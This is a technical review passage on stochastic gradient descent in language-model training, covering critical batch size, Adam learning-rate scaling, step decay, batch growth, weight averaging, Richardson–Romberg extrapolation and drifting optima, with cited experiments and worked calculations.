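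In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best loss after 10.4 billion tokens varied by at most 0.001 across batch sizes of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 when the batch size of 2 million was included. The table compares these measurements with the law; the last column was calculated for this report.

| Source | Training tokens | Criterion | Critical batch size | Law |
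|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | 600 billion | Loss within 0.01 of smaller batches | 17 million, late in training | 7.9 million |
| Li and colleagues | 100 billion | Preconditioned noise scale | 2 to 8 million | 3.4 million |
| Aach and colleagues | 20 billion | At most 20% overhead | Up to about 1 million | 1.6 million |
| *Rethinking Language Model Scaling* | 10.4 billion | Little change in best loss | Above 2 million | 1.2 million |

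The values are of the same order of magnitude as the law predicts, although every row uses a different criterion. A critical batch size is hard to interpret without its criterion, since a tolerance of 0.01 in the loss may allow a much larger batch than a limit on extra computation would.

### Where training departs from the theory

#### Adaptive optimizers

Adam changes how the floor depends on batch size. Its divisor for each coordinate is the root-mean-square gradient. In small batches, noise dominates this quantity, so the divisor is close to the noise's standard deviation, which shrinks as 1/√B. Inserting this into the loss-drop formula gives

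excess loss ≈ ¼ · (η/√B) · Σᵢ √Σᵢᵢ,

where Σᵢᵢ is the noise variance of coordinate i for a single sample (own calculation). A batch four times larger therefore halves the floor at a fixed learning rate, whereas with plain SGD it would cut the floor to a quarter. To keep the floor constant, the learning rate should grow like √B instead of in proportion to B.

Some experiments fit this rule. Aach and colleagues found nearly identical noise-scale curves in some of their language and diffusion runs when they quadrupled the batch size and doubled the learning rate. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling*, the best learning rate grew as B^0.56. Over the eightfold range of batch sizes tested, η/√B therefore rises by only about 13%, while η/B falls by 60% (own calculation).

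The square-root rule for Adam breaks down for large batches. Li and colleagues found that the best learning rate was lower for batches of 8,192 sequences than for batches of 512, whereas the rule predicts a rate four times higher. At 8,192, the batch exceeds the noise scale, so noise no longer dominates Adam's divisor. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) argues that no single rule can suit all directions. In its noisy quadratic model, as a direction's curvature rises relative to its noise, the best learning rate shifts from scaling with the square root of the batch size to scaling with the batch size itself.

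In a language-model experiment from the same paper, increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training worsened the loss, apparently mainly because of a few steep directions. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the steepest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of the resulting gap over the next 8% of training, while keeping them in an equal number of random directions barely helped.

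#### Changing curvature and noise

Curvature and noise both change during training, although the formula treats them as nearly constant. Qiu and colleagues found that the noise trace depended on the learning rate schedule, which they attribute to the learning rate's effect on curvature. Using the measured trace accounts for this dependence. They suggest that an earlier formula by Luo and colleagues predicted loss curves less well because it assumed constant noise. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient noise in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters grows with the weights' distance from their starting point.

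#### Runs that stop early

Few language models train long enough to reach a stationary distribution. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the loss began to depend on the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, only after enough steps, regardless of how many tokens the model had seen. With batches of 8,192 sequences, the loss still depended on the learning rate alone after 100 billion tokens, or about 12,500 steps. The same was true with batches of 512 after 5 billion tokens, or about 10,000 steps. Weight decay needs about 1/(ηλ) steps to erase the influence of old weights, which is 10,000 steps at ηλ = 0.0001 (own calculation).

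The drop in loss after decaying the learning rate measures the noise in the weights at that moment, which in flat directions may be well below the level it would eventually reach. A short decay also removes little of the noise in those directions. Both problems are harder to avoid with larger batches, because a fixed number of tokens then allows fewer steps. Comparing batch sizes at equal tokens therefore mixes the effect of less noise per step with the effect of less time to learn.

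## Lowering the floor: decay, larger batches, averaging and extrapolation

For small steps, the noise floor is proportional to η/B, so reducing the learning rate η or raising the batch size B during training lowers it. Averaging past weights lowers the error without changing the training run, but it leaves the stationary bias in place. Combining the averages from two learning rates can remove most of that bias. These methods assume a fixed optimum. If the optimum drifts, a learning rate that goes to zero eventually makes the error grow.

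### Decaying the learning rate

The two Robbins–Monro conditions correspond to the two terms of a standard error bound. For a smooth loss with curvature at most K and gradient noise of variance s², Hu and colleagues bound the average squared gradient, with each step weighted by its learning rate ηₜ, by

2(L(w₀) − L_min)/Σηₜ + Ks² · Σηₜ²/Σηₜ.

The first term is the remaining influence of the starting point, which vanishes if the learning rates sum to infinity. The second term comes from noise and vanishes if the squares of the learning rates also have a finite sum. This second condition is stricter than the bound requires, since with ηₜ proportional to 1/√t the squares have an infinite sum but the noise term still shrinks like log T/√T over T steps (own calculation).

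Decaying the learning rate reduces the noise but makes the starting error last longer. Hu and colleagues solve one schedule exactly, ηₜ = η/(2 + tηh) for a single weight with curvature h. After t steps, the mean error is (2 − ηh)/(2 + (t − 1)ηh) times the starting error, and the variance is tη²s²/(2 + (t − 1)ηh)². With h = s² = 1 and η = 0.1, the variance after 1,000 steps is 0.00096, compared with 0.053 at a constant rate of 0.1. However, 1.9% of the starting error remains, while the constant rate removes nearly all of it within a few hundred steps. If the weight starts 10 units from the optimum, the remaining error is 0.19, six times the typical error from noise (own calculation).

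In high-dimensional regression with uncorrelated inputs, the best schedule follows from the limiting equation for the loss. With E the squared weight error and time measured in units of d samples,

dE/dt = −2γE + γ²(E + σ²),

and the error falls fastest at γ = E/(E + σ²). Starting from zero weights with σ² = 1, this gives γ = 0.5 at first and about 1/t later, which is a learning rate of one over the number of steps taken. The excess loss is 0.057 after 10d samples and 0.0052 after 100d. The best fixed rates reach 0.066 and 0.009, so decay makes little difference in a short run but cuts the error by more than 40% in the longer one (own calculation).

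#### Polynomial and step decay

Correlated inputs make a 1/t schedule much less effective, because one learning rate has to serve directions with different curvatures. Under ηₜ = c/t, the starting error in a direction with curvature h shrinks like t^(−ch). To make it shrink like 1/t in the flattest direction, c must be about one over the smallest curvature. In a steeper direction, the noise then contributes an excess loss of

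(ch)²σ² / (2(2ch − 1)t).

This is σ²/(2t) for ch = 1 but about 25σ²/t for ch = 100, or 50 times as much (own calculation).

*The Step Decay Schedule* (Ge, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that no other power of t avoids the problem for the last iterate. The best achievable excess loss after T samples is of order σ²d/T. For schedules proportional to t^(−α), with α between ½ and 1, the paper constructs regression problems in which the last iterate's excess loss is larger than this by a factor of the condition number, which is roughly the mean squared length of the inputs divided by the smallest curvature. If the curvature has no positive lower bound, the factor is of order √T, up to logarithms.

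Step decay cuts the learning rate by a constant factor at regular intervals, and its last iterate is worse than the best achievable convergence rate by only a factor of log T. To see why, suppose the schedule halves the learning rate η after each of log₂T equal phases. The weight variance in each direction stays near ησ²/2 and falls with η until the phases are too short for the variance to adjust. In a direction with curvature h, this happens when η is about log₂T/(hT), which leaves an excess loss of about σ²log₂T/(4T). The curvature cancels, so the high learning rate that flat directions need no longer leaves extra noise in steep ones (own calculation).

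Ge and colleagues confirmed the difference by simulating a regression with two weights for 160,000 steps, after searching exhaustively over starting rates and decay parameters. As the condition number rose from 50 to 400, the final error grew proportionally under polynomial decay but did not grow under step decay. An exponential schedule, the continuous version of step decay, also compared favourably with polynomial schedules in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 images.

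Step decay requires a known end time, and no other schedule removes this requirement for the last iterate. Ge and colleagues prove that for any sequence of learning rates, a run that continues indefinitely keeps reaching weights whose error is worse than the best achievable by a factor of nearly the condition number.

### Growing the batch

When the steps are small, a larger batch can lower the noise floor about as much as reducing the learning rate by the same factor. In the earlier regression example with d = 1,000, σ² = 1 and η = 0.001, raising B from 1 to 10 gives a squared weight error of 0.05266, while cutting η to 0.0001 instead gives 0.05264 (own calculation).

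*From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2026) extends this to schedules that change both the learning rate η and the batch size B. It studies online SGD on a linear model with fixed random features and label noise. The gradient flow time τ determines how far learning has progressed, and the ratio B/η determines how much noise enters per unit of τ. Two runs with the same B/η at every τ should therefore have nearly the same loss, even if one decays the learning rate and the other grows the batch.

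They tested this by training language models with 124 and 300 million parameters using plain SGD. The loss curves for pairs of runs with matched B/η differed when plotted against the number of steps but nearly coincided when plotted against τ. A formula fitted to the loss under one schedule predicted the loss under another without refitting.

Doubling the batch takes half as many steps as halving the learning rate, but the same amount of data. Covering a small stretch Δτ takes Δτ/η steps and therefore (B/η)Δτ samples, and B/η is the same for both runs. Taking fewer steps helps if enough processors are available to handle the larger batch in parallel (own calculation).

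Batch size and learning rate trade off differently for other optimizers. With Muon, which orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix, Wang and colleagues found that runs coincided when they had the same B/η². The square-root rule for Adam implies the same ratio. Matching the effect of halving the learning rate then takes a batch four times larger, which uses twice as much data as the halving would over the same flow time (own calculation).

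#### Noise that entered early

Neither method can quickly undo noise from earlier in training. In a model with many different curvatures, the effect of a single disturbance decays as a power of its age, with an exponent Wang and colleagues call q, because the flattest directions keep it longest. Late in training, once old noise dominates, reducing new noise more aggressively stops helping, and the part of the loss due to label noise can't fall faster than τ^(−q). Their fits to three text datasets put q between 0.95 and 1.02. Raising B/η much faster than in proportion to τ should therefore help little further, and the gains did diminish in their language-model runs.

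They also derive how best to distribute a fixed amount of data over a run. At each moment, B/η should be proportional to the square root of the product of two quantities: the noise entering at that moment and the fraction of its effect that will survive to the end. With q = 1 and constant noise, B/η should be about ten times higher when 1% of the flow time remains than at the start (own calculation). This resembles the common practice of holding the learning rate constant for most of a run and decaying it near the end.

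#### When noise grows with distance

Another reason to grow the batch is that gradient noise can increase during training. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* models the noise variance at distance D from the starting weights as b²Dᵃ + g². The constants were estimated by moving the weights of untrained OLMo2 models in random directions and measuring the gradient noise at 50 distances. The fitted exponent a was 0.98 for 100 million parameters, 1.38 for 600 million and 1.49 for 1 billion. In the largest model, the variance reaches twice its starting value at a distance of about 530 (own calculation).

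The study's scheduler multiplies the starting batch size by 1 + (b²/g²)Dᵃ, rounded up to a power of two, so the estimated noise per batch never exceeds its initial level. The table compares it with two fixed batch sizes, each given the same number of tokens.

| Model | Batch size in sequences | Validation loss | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 32 | 3.461 | 30,518 |
| | 512 | 3.514 | 1,908 |
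| | Growing from 32 | 3.435 | 2,673 |
| 600 million | 32 | 2.919 | 183,106 |
| | 512 | 2.871 | 11,444 |
| | Growing from 32 | 2.848 | 14,824 |
| 1 billion | 64 | 2.685 | 152,588 |
| | 2,048 | 2.670 | 4,769 |
| | Growing from 64 | 2.633 | 8,015 |

The growing batch gave the lowest loss at every size, by more than the variation between seeds. However, the growing runs averaged about 370, 400 and 1,220 sequences per batch (own calculation), and the study did not try fixed batches of those sizes. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better average batch size rather than from growth. The noise measurements also come from random directions around untrained weights, which may not resemble the path of training.

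The experiment does not show that batch growth can replace decay. Every run used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly toward the end. When the scheduler multiplied the batch by k, it also multiplied the learning rate by √k, which leaves the floor unchanged under the square-root rule for Adam.

### Averaging the weights

Averaging leaves the noisy run alone and changes only which weights the user keeps. Summing the SGD update over n steps of a quadratic loss shows why it works. Let ē be the average weight error and ξ̄ the average gradient noise. Then

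Hē = −ξ̄ − (eₙ − e₀)/(ηn).

The last term shrinks like 1/n. The rest is the average of n independent noise terms, and its variance also shrinks like 1/n. In linear regression with small steps, the resulting excess loss is about dσ²/(2n), regardless of the learning rate and the curvatures (own calculation). Averaging can therefore reach the best achievable rate without learning-rate decay.

At a fixed step constant in high dimension, multiplicative noise raises the excess loss somewhat. With γ = 1 and σ² = 1, a single iterate has an excess loss of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.71. Averaging over the last 10d samples lowers the excess loss to 0.09, and averaging over the last 100d lowers it to 0.0099 and raises the alignment to 0.99 (own calculation).

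The window has to be long compared with the time the weights take to lose a disturbance. In practice, most users keep an exponential moving average (EMA), which at each step multiplies the old average by β and adds 1 − β times the current weights. Hu and colleagues give its variance relative to that of a single iterate:

(1 − β)(1 + βb) / ((1 + β)(1 − βb)), with b = 1 − ηh.

At β = 0.999, this is a 106-fold reduction for ηh = 0.1 but only a twofold one for ηh = 0.001 (own calculation). Slow averaging in flat directions is less harmful than these factors suggest. *A Simplified Analysis of SGD for Linear Regression with Weight Averaging* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) bounds the noise left after averaging N iterates. Only directions with curvature above 1/(ηN) each contribute the full amount of order σ²/N, and flatter ones contribute less, so the bound can be small even if d is much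 larger than N.

#### What averaging leaves behind

When the loss is not quadratic, a longer average converges to the stationary mean instead of the optimum. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their one-dimensional example, the expected loss of an EMA stays above the minimum by a fixed amount.

In phase retrieval, the fixed point of Rangriz's equations implies that the long-run average of the weights is m·w*, which has the right direction but the wrong length. At γ = 0.02 and σ² = 1, m is 0.9943, and averaging lowers the excess loss from 0.023 to 0.00019. Fitting one scale factor on fresh samples would correct the length and remove the remaining excess loss. This is inferred from the limiting equations and relies on the symmetry of the inputs (own calculation).

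At this learning rate, averaging removes over 99% of the excess loss, and the remaining bias matters only for some applications, such as confidence intervals. It also matters at larger step constants, where m is much further from 1.

#### Language models without decay

In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked whether averaging can replace decay when the length of training isn't known in advance. They first analyzed linear regression in which the kth direction has curvature proportional to k^(−a) and the signal along it contributes to the loss in proportion to k^(−b). If b ≤ a, earlier work shows that averaging with a constant learning rate suffices. For b between a and 2a, they prove that averaging with a learning rate proportional to t^(−(1 − a/b)) reaches the best possible exponent, up to logarithmic factors. This rate never decays faster than 1/√t and does not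 depend on the end time.

They then trained language models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, using either a constant learning rate or one that eventually falls like 1/√t. They evaluated an EMA of the weights whose half-life was always about 4% of the steps so far. The comparison was demanding because they tuned a separate cosine-decay run for each training length, while the averaged results for every length came from checkpoints of a single run. The smaller model trained for up to 32 times its Chinchilla budget of 20 tokens per parameter, and the larger one for up to 16 times, or about 106 billion tokens in both cases.

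The averaged runs stayed close to the tuned cosine runs throughout. A stricter test used only the settings that had performed best at four times the Chinchilla budget. At longer durations, the 150-million-parameter model's loss was at most 0.0051 above cosine with a constant learning rate and at most 0.0041 above it with the 1/√t rate. For the 300-million-parameter model, both schedules beat cosine from four times the Chinchilla budget onward.

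A second experiment tested whether decay helps by suppressing noise. If it does, decay should be unnecessary when a large batch already suppresses the noise, and a high learning rate should be better because it learns faster. With a batch of 4,096 sequences instead of 256, the constant rate with averaging generally beat the cosine schedule at every length beyond the first Chinchilla budget, and it also beat the 1/√t schedule. This is good evidence that decay in these models mainly reduces noise. The runs used AdamW without weight decay and models far smaller than current ones, so the result may not carry over to standard large-scale training.

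#### Diffusion models

Hu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about averaging in October 2026. They trained a 675-million-parameter image generator and measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Averaging helped, since removing the EMA from a constant-rate run worsened FID by 1.8 to 4.4 points. But adding decay to the EMA improved FID further at four of the five starting points they tried and hurt slightly at the other. After 400,000 steps, FID was 9.21 for a constant rate with EMA, 9.12 with EMA and a 40,000-step decay before the measurement, and 9.49 with decay but no EMA.

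The best result, 9.05, came from Schedule-Free (Defazio et al., 2024). It keeps a base sequence z that takes steps of constant size, and a running average x of that sequence. It computes the gradient at a point between them, y = (1 − β)z + βx, so the average affects training, unlike an EMA. At a given learning rate, the variance of y is about 1 − β times that of ordinary SGD iterates. The bias is proportional to this variance, so at β = 0.9 it falls to about a tenth, but it does not disappear while β and the learning rate are fixed (own calculation).

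After 800,000 steps, FID on a larger sample was 1.87 for Schedule-Free and 2.08 for the constant rate with EMA. These gains do not show that stationary bias was the problem. Schedule-Free used a learning rate four times higher, a rate at which ordinary AdamW became unstable, so it may just have learned faster. The EMA window also differed from the one in *Anytime Pretraining*, with a fixed half-life of about 6,900 steps, or 1.7% of the run at 400,000 steps, compared with 4% for the language models (own calculation). Meterez and colleagues mention earlier language-model experiments in which averaging over a fixed window also did not fully match decay.

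### Extrapolating from two learning rates

The leading part of the stationary bias is proportional to the learning rate, so two runs contain enough information to cancel it. Richardson–Romberg extrapolation takes the average weights w̄ from a run at rate η and another at 2η, and combines them as

2w̄(η) − w̄(2η).

If the means are w* + ηΔ₁ + η²Δ₂ and w* + 2ηΔ₁ + 4η²Δ₂, the combination has mean w* − 2η²Δ₂. This removes the first-order bias but doubles the second-order bias and reverses its sign. The table shows the effect for phase retrieval with σ² = 1, assuming the averages are long enough to remove all fluctuation (own calculation).

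| Weights | m | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average at γ = 0.02 | 0.9943 | 0.00019 |
| Average at γ = 0.04 | 0.9868 | 0.0010 |
| Combination | 1.0018 | 0.00002 |

The signal error falls from 0.0057 to 0.0018. At larger steps the second-order term dominates and extrapolation increases the error. With γ = 0.05 and 0.1, the averages have m = 0.982 and 0.935, and combining them gives 1.029, which is further from 1 than 0.982 is (own calculation).

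The same combination works on correlated streams when the learning rate is small enough for the bias to be proportional to it. In the two-sample stream described earlier, with a repeat probability of 0.75, the mean weight is 0.0059 at η = 0.01 and 0.0116 at η = 0.02, and the combination gives 0.0002. With a repeat probability of 0.99, the samples mix too slowly for the bias to be proportional to η, and extrapolation reduces the bias only from 0.16 to 0.10 (own calculation).

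How much the combination increases the variance depends on whether the two runs share their data. If they use separate streams, its variance is 4 + 1 = 5 times that of a single average of the same length (own calculation). If both process the same samples, their averages contain nearly the same noise term −H⁻¹ξ̄, so doubling one average and subtracting the other leaves this term nearly unchanged. Sheshukova, Belomestny and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* that with shared data only the smaller variance terms increase. The main drawback is then extra computation, since every sample needs two gradients.

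They also quantify how much the lower bias reduces the error. For n samples, the typical error of any good average has a leading term of order n^(−1/2), which extrapolation does not change. Without extrapolation, the best learning rate makes the next term of order n^(−2/3) in their bound. Extrapolation allows a larger learning rate, and the term falls to order n^(−3/4). At a million samples, these two powers are 0.0001 and 0.00003, compared with 0.001 for the leading term (own calculation). The improvement is therefore small when the learning rate is tuned to the length of the run, and larger when the rate has to stay fixed. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss with bounded third and fourth derivatives, in a fixed dimension.

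Their simulation supports the n^(−3/4) rate but does not test the cancellation of bias. It uses the loss θ² + cos θ with Gaussian noise. Both are symmetric around the optimum, so the average at each learning rate is already unbiased.

### When the optimum moves

Data streams often change over time, and the best weights change with them. Suppose that each of the d true weights takes an independent random step of variance q between updates. In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, one sample per step and a small learning rate, the squared weight error V then follows

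V_new = (1 − 2η)V + η²dσ² + dq.

Setting V_new = V gives

V = ηdσ²/2 + dq/(2η).

The first term is the usual noise floor in terms of squared weight error, and the second is the lag behind the moving optimum. As Widrow, McCool and colleagues found for the LMS filter, the two are equal at the best fixed rate,

η = √q/σ,

where V = dσ√q (own calculation).

For example, with d = 1,000, σ² = 1 and q = 10⁻⁸, the optimum moves about 0.1 every 1,000 steps, and the best rate is η = 0.0001, or γ = 0.1. At that rate the excess loss, including the multiplicative noise, is 0.053, about twice the floor for a fixed optimum. At a tenth of the rate it is 0.25, almost all from lag, and at ten times the rate it is 0.51, almost all from noise. If training runs at the best rate and then stops, the squared error of the frozen weights doubles after about 10,000 steps. The error also grows under a schedule that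 decays to zero, once its steps become too small to follow the drift (own calculation).

Larger batches do not help if the drift happens per sample. Each step then covers B samples, so the optimum moves B times as much between steps, and V depends on η and B only through η/B. Averaging does not help at the best learning rate either, because SGD with a constant learning rate already weights recent samples more than old ones, and a further average adds lag. If the noise and the drift are Gaussian, no method can estimate the current weights more accurately than the Kalman filter, whose squared error is also dσ√q as long as this is small compared with σ² (own calculation).

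Hu and colleagues saw a possible case of this in a method that trains an image generator together with a guidance model, which continually adapts to the generator's changing output. Using Schedule-Free for the generator improved image quality at all three checkpoints, but using it only for the guidance model made quality worse at all three. The guidance model's average covers an ever longer history, so it may have lagged behind the generator's changes. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that a better-optimised guidance model need not produce better images. The experiment's results are consistent with both explanations.
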